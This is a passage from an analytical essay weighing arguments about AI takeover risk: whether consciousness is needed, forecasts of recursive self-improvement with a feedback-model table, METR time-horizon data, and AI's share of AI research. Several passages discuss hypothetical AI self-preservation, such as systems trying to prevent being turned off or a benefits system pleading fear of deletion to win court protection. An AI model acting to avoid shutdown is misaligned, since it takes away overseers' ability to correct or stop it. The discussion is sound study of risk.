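The usual reply to Searle relies on functional goals. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, asks readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue controls a robotic knight that can crush them. They would need to know which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so. Their chances of survival wouldn't depend on whether it meets Searle's definition of a chess player.

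MIRI also cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty code. This example is weaker because it shows that software can do great damage without malice, but not that it can do so against people who try to stop it. Deep Blue did beat an opponent who was doing his best to win, and it adjusted to moves its programmers had not foreseen. However, it only had to deal with sixty-four squares and fixed rules. Its win refutes the claim that strategic behaviour always needs conscious experience, but leaves open whether a machine could behave as strategically in a world of armies, markets and power stations.

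MIRI points out that Bostrom's book leaves open whether a superintelligence would have experiences, and that a footnote calls the question of "true intentionality" apparently irrelevant to the book's concerns. Searle mentioned neither passage. He also wrote that a machine's behaviour is irrelevant if its inner processes are wrong. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, took the opposite view, because an AI system that ran the world economy would endanger people through its behaviour, whatever was going on inside it.

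The AI researcher Stuart Russell made the same point in a reply that MIRI quotes. He worried about the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". A machine that excels at pursuing an objective covering only some of the things people value will often push the others to extremes, and it doesn't need to resent anybody to do so.

Russell later made this point with a thought experiment, which VanRullen quotes. Suppose someone analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy the human race. A colleague then reveals that the program will also be conscious while it runs. The prediction stays the same, because the computer will follow the same code either way.

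The example is convincing partly because the analyst already knows what the program will do. Nobody can yet read a large neural network so completely. If people learned that such a network was conscious, they might reasonably take this as evidence of something they had missed, for instance that it avoids certain states the way an animal avoids pain. So the discovery could change predictions made without a full understanding of the network. But consciousness still wouldn't add a force that acts on the machine from outside its program, and the popular story of a computer that wakes up and throws off its instructions requires such a force.

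In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more formal reason to separate planning from experience. They discuss AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal decision-maker that comes from Hutter. AIXI works roughly as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A program that is one bit longer therefore counts half as much.
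3. It uses the weighted programs to predict how much reward each possible way of acting would bring before a chosen end date.
4. It takes the next action from the way of acting with the highest expected total, and starts again after the next observation.

None of AIXI's steps is defined in terms of feelings, yet an agent that could carry them out would be vastly better than any human at a huge range of tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody can build such an agent, because it would need unlimited computation. A real machine has to take shortcuts, and a critic could argue that consciousness is one of the shortcuts that evolved in brains. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that consciousness might be necessary for some subtler reason that AIXI leaves out. AIXI shows only that nothing in the concept of planning requires conscious experience.

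A takeover may not require consciousness, because different mechanisms can produce the same result. Fireflies make light with an enzyme, while deep-sea anglerfish house glowing bacteria. Similarly, people investigate a strange noise because they feel curious, but another system could have a different mechanism that leads it to investigate. In humans the behaviour and the feeling come together, much as a sneeze comes with the sensation of sneezing, but a body without a brain could in principle go through all the motions of sneezing.

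These analogies make it reasonable to expect more than one route to most abilities, but they can't show that every ability has a second route. MIRI concedes this in its reply to Searle, since nobody knows which problem consciousness evolved to solve in humans, or whether it is a side effect of something else. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that "not necessary" doesn't mean "won't happen". Companies train AI systems to predict what people will say, and this training might reproduce some of the machinery of human feeling. Whether any of these systems, conscious or not, would have reasons to seek power is a separate question.

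### VanRullen's two axes

In a paper revised in May 2026, VanRullen treats intelligence and consciousness as the two axes of a graph. Humans are high on both, while a philosophical "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves intelligently but experiences nothing, is high only on intelligence. In his view, as a first approximation, existential risk rises with intelligence and does not depend on how conscious a system is. He leaves out misuse, where the danger comes mostly from the user.

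VanRullen places current AI relatively low on both axes, consciousness and intelligence. His case on consciousness relies on grounding, which is knowledge of how words, sights, actions and memories relate to one another. People connect the word "chocolate" with other words, but also with a smell, a taste and perhaps a grandmother's kitchen. Language models learn mainly how words occur with other words, and VanRullen thinks adding pictures or actions afterwards does not give them the same foundation. He assumes that consciousness requires grounding and that current AI systems lack grounding, and he calls both assumptions reasonable but unproven. His low placement for intelligence is more disputable, as he recognises. He thinks AI systems still generalise poorly outside their training, and that they do well on tests largely because companies now train them on so much.

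VanRullen then imagines a method that, like the fairy's wand in *Pinocchio*, makes an existing AI conscious without changing its intelligence. The result would be a conscious being with the intelligence of a cockroach, a mouse or possibly a parrot. It is hard to see how such a being would end humanity. He concludes that consciousness by itself does not raise existential risk, and that the danger begins at some level of intelligence, probably between human level and far above it. He quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also expects the capabilities and intentions of such systems to matter most.

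The example is more persuasive than it should be because it uses a weak system. VanRullen himself calls the comparison with animals deceptive, and someone who thinks current AI is far more capable than a mouse can repeat the experiment with a system that could run a military campaign. That system would be just as dangerous after the wand touched it as before, but only because the experiment holds its intelligence fixed. Searle's claim also concerns the opposite case, so testing it would require removing consciousness from a very capable system, or building such a system without consciousness, and seeing whether it could still pursue a goal.

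The graph therefore shows less than it seems to, because two properties can be separate ideas and still occur together in every machine anyone can build. Seth thinks consciousness and intelligence don't look independent in practice. Regret, for example, plausibly requires the ability to compare what happened with what would have followed from another choice. VanRullen himself discusses two exceptions, which would affect the risk in opposite directions.

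#### Consciousness as a source of empathy

A conscious AI might be safer because empathy means sharing another being's feelings, which a system without feelings can't do. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has argued that computers without the capacity for empathy are sociopaths, and that giving them consciousness is therefore urgent. VanRullen knows of at least two companies that say they aim to promote artificial consciousness partly to reduce existential risk.

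He claims only that this could happen. A machine might also need something like a human body, or a model of other minds, before it could feel for people. Humans are conscious and have still built nuclear arsenals. But if consciousness did tend to make machines kinder, people who came to doubt that machines could be conscious should expect less kind machines and raise their estimate of the chance of a takeover. The argument from uncertainty works only if that estimate falls.

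#### Consciousness as a condition of high capability

VanRullen's other exception is "conscious supremacy". He adapts the name from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi, by analogy with the tasks that quantum computers may do far more easily than ordinary ones. Scientists have suggested that consciousness helps with grounded thinking, monitoring one's own thought, forming concepts and slow, deliberate reasoning. If some of these abilities are impossible without consciousness, companies that only enlarge their present systems will eventually get stuck. To get further, they would have to make systems that are conscious, whether deliberately or by accident. The most dangerous systems would then all be conscious, but they would still be dangerous because of their capability.

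Of the two exceptions, only this one could support the argument from uncertainty, and only with a further claim. If advanced planning requires consciousness and the right computation produces consciousness, companies that build advanced planners will also have built conscious machines, perhaps without noticing, and consciousness will have been no extra obstacle. A lack of consciousness prevents a sudden takeover only if dangerous capability requires consciousness and machines cannot have it, or cannot have it for a very long time. Someone who gives the first of these two conditions a probability of 0.3 and the second 0.5, and treats them as independent, should reduce their estimate of sudden takeover by 15 percent. In the earlier invented example, a doubt of 0.5 about consciousness cut the estimate in half.

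Conscious supremacy would probably make both kinds of takeover less likely, especially the sudden kind. A gradual takeover would be less likely because an AI that could never plan or reason as well as a person would be a poor replacement for generals, ministers and judges, so people would be likely to keep those jobs. They could still lose lesser decisions to AI, such as approving loans, which plainly doesn't require conscious experience.

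Those who claim that a takeover requires consciousness also need to say which ability unconscious machines would lack. Searle thought that a system cut off from consciousness could not do much of anything cognitive, yet Deep Blue produced winning moves. He could answer that Deep Blue was not really playing chess, but its moves could still defeat an opponent. A useful version of the claim would name something that a takeover requires, such as recovering from the failure of a long plan, and predict that no unconscious machine will do it. This prediction would be hard to test, because people who saw a machine succeed could always conclude that it was conscious. But they would then have to accept that conscious machines exist, so the need for consciousness would no longer prevent a takeover.

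VanRullen adds that if both exceptions held in just the right way, the risk might disappear, because no unconscious machine would be capable enough to be dangerous and every conscious one would be kind. He calls this "probably wishful thinking".

### Whose fears depend on conscious machines

Writers who warn of uncontrolled AI may still sometimes bring consciousness into it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined the assumptions behind academic papers on existential risk from AI. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 items, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each of the 81 papers and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated time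 and probability, and which social and material conditions it considered.

Bareis and colleagues report that "a considerable proportion" of the papers in their corpus define uncontrolled AI partly by mental states such as consciousness, sentience, autonomy or moral feeling. They give no count. The nine works they cite would be 11 percent of the corpus, but these are only examples, so the true share could be much higher. One paper defines intelligent machines as sentient. Another expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality, and a third divides the future into before and after machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues object that such papers tend to take machine consciousness for granted and don't show how more computing power would produce it.

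The objection is fair to those three, but it is harder to use as evidence about the whole field, partly because the category is so broad. Autonomy can mean just acting without supervision, which a machine could do without conscious experience. The review also lists four of the nine works as examples of defining AI by what it can do. One of the four says that dangerous systems would presumably have to surpass people in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Another is about whether AI could suffer, which is a moral question even if no machine ever threatens anybody.

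The review is also limited to articles in indexed journals, and Bareis and colleagues accept that this leaves out some of the views in the field. Much of the debate has taken place in books and on websites, including Bostrom's book and most of the replies to Searle. They also say openly that they consider the catastrophic scenarios speculative and want policymakers to attend to present harms. Their readings may still be accurate, but they are interpretations, and without a count nobody can check how common the pattern is. Doubt about machine consciousness weakens the takeover scenarios that depend on it, but not Russell's or Carlsmith's, which don't.

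### When people believe that AI is conscious

Beliefs about consciousness can affect who keeps control even if no machine is ever conscious. According to Scientific American's *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, dozens of ChatGPT users wrote to its author early in 2025 because the chatbot had claimed to be "waking up". Better science may not settle such cases quickly, because companies could have reasons to make their products seem conscious, and a system trained on human writing can describe an inner life fluently whether or not it has one.

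In "Illusions of AI consciousness", published in *Science*, Bengio and his doctoral student Eric Elmoznino expect that people who see AI systems as conscious may want to give them moral status or legal rights. Existing institutions would fit such citizens badly, because an AI system can copy itself and may never die. One vote per person would mean little if one voter could quickly make a million copies of itself. A blog post replying to them, *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"*, quotes their main passages.

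Bengio and Elmoznino worry most that people who sympathise with an AI system might give it the goal of preserving itself. A sufficiently intelligent system with that goal would try to make sure that nobody could turn it off. If it also had a legal right to exist, a government that wanted to shut it down for safety reasons might have to break its own laws. They compare this with nuclear disarmament, which is difficult even though nobody claims that bombs have a right to survive. They recommend building AI systems that both seem and are more like tools.

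The blog post supports the recommendation but argues that parts of the reasoning are hasty. Self-preservation comes in many forms, and a system with limited abilities and otherwise acceptable goals might have a mild form of it without resisting shutdown. AI systems could also acquire dangerous survival goals for reasons unrelated to people's sympathy for them, so preventing the appearance of consciousness would remove only a small part of the risk. Refusing AI systems rights is also dangerous, because a system with goals unlike ours may cooperate less with people who offer it no protection, and if it is conscious, they may be treating it very badly.

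VanRullen illustrates the same two errors with films. In *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI that is probably not yet conscious. In his reading of *I, Robot*, people treat conscious machines as mere tools, and he thinks such mistreatment could make harmless machines dangerous. Guarding against one error tends to make the other more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that conscious AI would deserve rights and good treatment, and also that people must prevent it from becoming superintelligent before they know how to make it safe. These positions are consistent, but a government that accepted the first might find it much harder to act on the second.

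This could contribute to a gradual takeover without anyone acting foolishly. Suppose a city's benefits system tells callers it is afraid of deletion. A charity asks a court to protect it, and the court orders the city to keep it running until a hearing. Parliament later extends the protection to similar systems, and each delay makes the city more dependent on the software it meant to replace. In the EA Forum discussion *not understanding sentience is a significant x risk*, one commenter feared that very moral people might allow, or even help, resources to pass from humans and animals to supposedly happy machines. The reply was that AI welfare need not come at anyone else's expense. That may be true, but it is harder for humans and an AI system to share control over whether the system is shut down.

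A gradual takeover through sympathy and law could happen even if machines have no experiences. Many people would have to believe that machines have them, or be unsure enough to hesitate, and courts and parliaments would have to act on that belief. This scenario therefore depends on what people believe, which is at least easier to study than whether machines have experiences. The same hesitation could help a sudden takeover. A ten-day court order against shutting down a data centre could decide the outcome of a takeover that lasts eleven weeks, whereas over thirty years a court would have time to hear an appeal and reverse itself.

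## Must human intelligence be understood before machines exceed it

Good expected that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. Neuroscientists still have no agreed account of how a brain follows a conversation, or how a child learns a new game from two or three examples. If Good was right, machines will not surpass people until scientists understand such abilities better, and doubt about whether they will is also a reason to doubt every scenario that includes a superhuman machine.

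### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made this case in MIT Technology Review in 2011, in reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman machines to transform the world by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. To understand the brain by 2045, scientists would have to make progress far faster than they do now.

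Allen and Greaves expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that the brain's neural structure gets harder to understand as people learn more about it, since a closer look always reveals more variation. In an extract reprinted in *Existential risk from AI*, they suppose that Kurzweil's singularity might occur one day, but only after a very long time.

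In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reached a similar view from the history of AI, arguing that researchers keep making overconfident predictions because people know so little about their own intelligence. She wrote that researchers assume success at a narrow task is a first step toward general intelligence, and that they describe programs with words such as "read" and "understand", which suggest abilities the programs may not have. Her argument is a good reason to distrust any confident date for machines exceeding human intelligence, but a weaker reason to expect a late one, since people who don't know what intelligence requires can't know how much of it machines still lack.

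Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went furthest, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and body, and that reproducing it in a computer would require a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour well enough. Astronomers can calculate an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody has an equation for the next sentence in a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith think no such model is possible for systems of this kind, which keep changing and depend on their history and surroundings.

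Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weakest where it moves from reproducing human intelligence to exceeding it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. They can answer that the world lacks the fixed rules of chess, so their argument depends on the claim that no machine can act effectively in open-ended situations without a model of how people do it. People can test that prediction without first understanding how the brain works.

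### Far off, or slow once near

Allen and Greaves claimed that superhuman AI is far off. Someone can accept this and still expect it to arrive suddenly. Even if machines surpass people in 2150 instead of 2040, the final stage of progress could take either weeks or decades.

If a gradual loss of control needs only moderately capable software, it could be complete before any superhuman machine exists. The delay should therefore shift forecasts limited to the years before 2070 towards the gradual scenario. But a long delay could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If the missing ingredient is a single scientific insight, and companies keep building data centres for a century while they look for it, whoever finds it could immediately use it on far more computers than exist today.

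Slow progress, even once machines are close to human level or past it, would directly favour a gradual takeover over a sudden one. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argued that progress will be slow in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He said that thinking faster isn't the same as thinking better, since a dog whose brain ran a thousand times faster still wouldn't play chess. He also separated the ability to do a task from the ability to improve at it. A superb violinist may not know how to build a better violin, and a machine that does everything people do may be no better than people at improving machines. Finally, he argued that each improvement may be smaller than the one before. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, their total never exceeds 2, however many generations of machines there are.

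In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19 percent, and the gains would keep shrinking, so that together they would only double the first AI's intelligence. Gwern quotes an older version in which the AI's successor is only 70 percent as intelligent as the AI. Both figures come from the square root of two, about 1.41, which is 41 percent more than 1 and 71 percent of 2.

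Both versions treat added difficulty as a limit on how far progress can go. But a designer can usually spend longer on a harder problem, so quadratic difficulty should slow progress rather than stop it. Slower progress would still be enough to support Naam's conclusion that there will be no runaway.

His other example is Intel, which has used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors. Those processors helped design the next ones, yet performance took about as long to double each time. The example shows that a feedback loop needn't run away, though Intel's chips automated only a small part of the company's work. People still designed the products, and factories still took years to build.

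### Building without understanding

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it. Chalmers argued from this that people can produce it too, since they can plan ahead and evolution can't. The comparison has two weaknesses. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and no laboratory can run a search on that scale. Also, intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so its success on Earth is little evidence of how hard the task was.

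Modern AI is stronger evidence against Allen and Greaves's view. A neural network begins as billions of numbers set at random. During training, a program gives the network a piece of text with the next word hidden, measures how badly the network predicts that word, and adjusts every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The developers choose the network's structure, the data and the measure of error. They don't have to know how a person understands a sentence, and they often can't explain how the finished network does it. This is a version of the third route, creating something from scratch, without the theory of how the mind works that seemed necessary.

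Cannon (2011) had made the general point in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, within days of Allen and Greaves's article, but applied it to the second route. With good enough scans, he argued, engineers can model and simulate a system they don't understand. Naam also believes copying a brain is possible, but he explains how much a copy might leave out. IBM's Blue Brain project ran a simulation about the size of a cat's brain, with 1.6 billion neurons, at one six-hundredth of natural speed. It had no glial cells, which help with thinking, and no receptors for drugs or the brain's own chemicals to act on. Without understanding the brain, no one can say in advance which of these omissions matter.

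So the premise is false as a general rule, because machines already beat people at many tasks whose human version nobody can explain. A narrower version survives, in which training without understanding works up to a point and then stops. The usual candidate for that point is learning from few examples, which people do far better than neural networks. Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, writes that general intelligence will require new ideas as well as better code. He may be right, but a new idea about how machines learn needn't come from neuroscience. (If high intelligence turned out to require consciousness, the missing idea would be harder to find.)

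### Chalmers's extendible methods and Thorstad's reply

Even if people do build a machine as intelligent as themselves, they might be unable to go further. Chalmers argued that they probably could:

1. If people build human-level AI, they will build it by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems.
2. If they have an extendible method, they will be able to extend it soon afterwards.
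3. Extending the method yields AI that is more intelligent than any human.
4. So, unless something prevents it, such AI will follow soon after human-level AI.

Having children is not an extendible method, because parents can't produce a genius by trying harder. Copying a brain might not be one either, since a perfect copy of an ordinary brain would have only ordinary intelligence. Training a neural network looks much more extendible. Developers have repeatedly produced better systems by adding data and computing power, without needing a new theory of intelligence each time.

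To get from there to machines far more intelligent than people, Chalmers needed the stronger assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can always build one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the series has no end. In support, he argued that Turing was not so much more intelligent than an average person but was far better at designing machines.

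The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this assumption. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human level, but asks why growth should then continue at such a rate. In most fields, good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Computers became much more powerful, but only because the research effort grew. Turing's example doesn't answer this objection, because he worked when the field was new, and an equally gifted person today would find many of the best ideas already taken.

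Diminishing returns alone don't refute Chalmers's argument, because AI could also supply more researchers. If ideas become twice as hard to find while the number of AI researchers grows fourfold, progress speeds up. Neither side can settle which effect is larger without estimating the size of both.

### The feedback model

Economists and AI researchers compare the two effects with a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software capability doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. In symbols, where *S* is software capability and *R* is cumulative research:

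S ∝ R^r

Suppose that AI does all the research and that twice as much capability means twice as much research per year. Research then accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*. Each doubling of capability requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), while the research rate only doubles, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If *r* is above 1, this factor is less than 1 and growth accelerates. At *r* = 1.2 each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, and at *r* = 0.8 it takes about 1.19 times as long. Naam's quadratic difficulty corresponds to *r* = 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

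The table follows ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, when the first takes four and a half months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.72 times as long | 1 week | 15 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 7 weeks | 28 months |
| 1.0 | equally long | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 21 months | 9 years |
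| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 192 years | 384 years |

The timelines for *r* = 1.2 and *r* = 0.8 differ by about seven years, which matters a lot to a government trying to respond, but neither begins with a sudden explosion. At *r* = 1.2, growth is only moderately faster than the present pace for the first year. At *r* = 1.9, doublings shorten from months to days, so most of the change happens after most of the warning time has passed.

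*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that software improvements alone now double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Its authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper also estimates how many researchers AI could supply. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and an AI system working on a research task uses about 500,000 in what would be one person's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. This assumes that AI systems with expert ability would cost no more to run than today's.

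### Estimates of *r*

The best-known estimates of *r* for AI come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held and nothing else limited progress, automated research would accelerate.

The ranges around these estimates are very wide. Chan and colleagues report 90 percent intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21 for the three subfields, and two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield. This gives a student with one paper the same weight as the leader of a large laboratory, and it misses ideas that came from neighbouring fields.

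A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger computers, in which case *r* would be lower once computing power stopped growing. Most estimates also cover only the first and largest stage of training. Including later refinements, which have added a good deal to what AI systems can do, would raise *r*.

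Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. Their version of the model has an extra parameter whose value implies that doubling the research workforce produces about 2.6 times as much progress. This is a surprising assumption, because they also point out that researchers duplicate one another's work and can't always divide it up. If doubling the workforce only doubled progress, the same *r* of about 1.4 would give a tenfold pace after nearly two years.

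### Computing power, experiments and data

The model leaves out everything AI research needs besides researchers, most importantly computing power for experiments. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs, and the other 90 percent for experiments and other work that never reached a public product. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, then, as Chan and colleagues concede, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training by the same proportion. No one knows whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers already use very small systems to predict how large ones will behave, but the value of some ideas becomes clear only at full scale.

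*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. If millions of AI researchers then raised algorithmic quality to 1,000 in a month, capability would stay at 10,000 until somebody built more data centres. Nobody thinks reality is quite this severe, but there is good evidence that many past algorithmic improvements helped large systems much more than small ones.

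Training time can also be a limit, because the largest runs take three months or more. If every doubling needed a new run of that length, the one-week doublings in the table could not happen. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving the same system after training, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows.

A shortage of data limits some abilities much more than others. An AI system learning to prove theorems can make a million attempts, check which ones work, and learn from those. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimistic view that AI will first automate AI research, where results are easy to check, and then work out how to learn everything else from little data. A 2026 post, *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without problems to practice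 on, and that in most areas these come only from slow and costly contact with the real world.

If that is right, AI might improve at a runaway pace in some areas and slowly in others. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It would favour software, mathematics and related fields. This is only partly reassuring about a sudden takeover. A narrow acceleration might barely improve the abilities needed to run a country's supply lines or win over its generals, but breaking into computers is mostly a software problem, and a machine can practise it at great speed.

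### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has the most widely used measure of how much work they can do alone. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI system attempt the same tasks. They use the results to estimate the system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. A system with a horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

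According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later measurements, the horizon grew from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to three and a half hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In the January figures, it doubled roughly every three months after 2024, though later estimates put the recent doubling time nearer to four months.

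METR has since estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and warned in May 2026 that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its present tasks. Too few of them take a person several days, so the result depends heavily on how a system does on a handful. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on them. Without reliable measurements of longer horizons, METR can't show whether progress is speeding up now.

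Chan and colleagues nevertheless extrapolate to research projects of several months by mid-2028. A task length of twelve hours in February 2026, doubling every four months, reaches about 1,500 hours by June 2028, or roughly nine months of full-time work. The extrapolation assumes that long projects differ from short ones only in length. But a person who spends nine months on a research project also has to decide which questions are worth asking and whether to abandon them partway through, and METR's scored tasks hardly test these decisions.

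### AI in AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. It also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. A programmer who writes eight times as much code has not necessarily discovered anything. Marcus says the figures show only faster coding under human control.

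Other figures are harder to dismiss that way. Anthropic compared AI and human choices about the next step in a research project. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choice was rated better than the human researcher's 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025. Anthropic also reports that AI completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from about 1 percent early that year. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it sells those models.

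OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In September it announced that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's account of the announcement. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete.

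The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, also offers a test of whether AI can advance research once the easy gains are gone. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people had achieved a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, and each further one percent took an estimated sixteen hours of work. METR started six AI models from a late, highly optimized record and let each spend up to $10,000 on computing. The models made only small contributions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such a system to a robot that quickly picks the apples on the low branches but leaves the high ones for people. On this view, rapid progress in the first month of using AI researchers is weak evidence about progress in the second year.

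### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI already improves AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the score. Because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, they assume that doubling research effort doubles efficiency (*r* = 1). For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

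Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. The benefit had been close to zero in early 2025, and the company's models had gained 16 points since then. Spreading the fourfold increase over those 16 points, the actual gain is estimated at about 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under half instead of doubling it.

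Both numbers are rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and faster engineers don't speed up experiments that are waiting for computers. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the same calculation gives 2 to 4 percent per point, which would make the loop about four to seven times too weak.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If *r* were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, research effort would have to rise by only 44 percent for each doubling of software efficiency. The 9 percent figure would then be just enough, and the self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on *r*, which nobody has measured well.

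In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam reads the evidence more sceptically. He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden jump, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should bring a smaller gain in speed, and overall progress shows no acceleration yet. Smith adds an economic argument from Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last.

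Naam's last point is now in dispute. Smith also describes a newer METR report on Anthropic's internal research, which found that the company's progress accelerated in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of it. The measurements use Anthropic's own capability index and other data that outsiders can't check. Even if METR's guess is right, the acceleration need not sustain itself. A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still makes research faster, as better chips did for Intel, but the extra speed would fade if the company stopped adding people and computers.

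The writer Dwarkesh Patel expects the loop to strengthen suddenly, because AI research resembles mathematics. He notes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and says that one recently solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Both fields reward persistence and have plenty of overlooked easy problems. However, mathematicians, unlike AI researchers, don't have to wait for computing time to find out whether they are right.

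Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), in *Economics of recursive self improvement*, written for METR about the same paper, say they know many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out but find none of the evidence for them overwhelming. They can't rule out a rapid and extended one. AI companies could help narrow the range of possibilities by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, but they don't. Until they do, a sceptic of sudden takeover can reasonably argue that the self-improvement loop is probably still too weak, and can roughly estimate how weak. That is a better argument than saying we don't understand the human brain, but it may no longer hold if the estimate changes.

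## Would machines seek power

A self-sustaining loop of self-improvement would produce very capable machines, but a takeover would also require those machines to seek control. Many people see no reason why they would. This is the third doubt in the argument from uncertainty about minds, that machines may never have motives of their own.

### Dominance as an evolved drive

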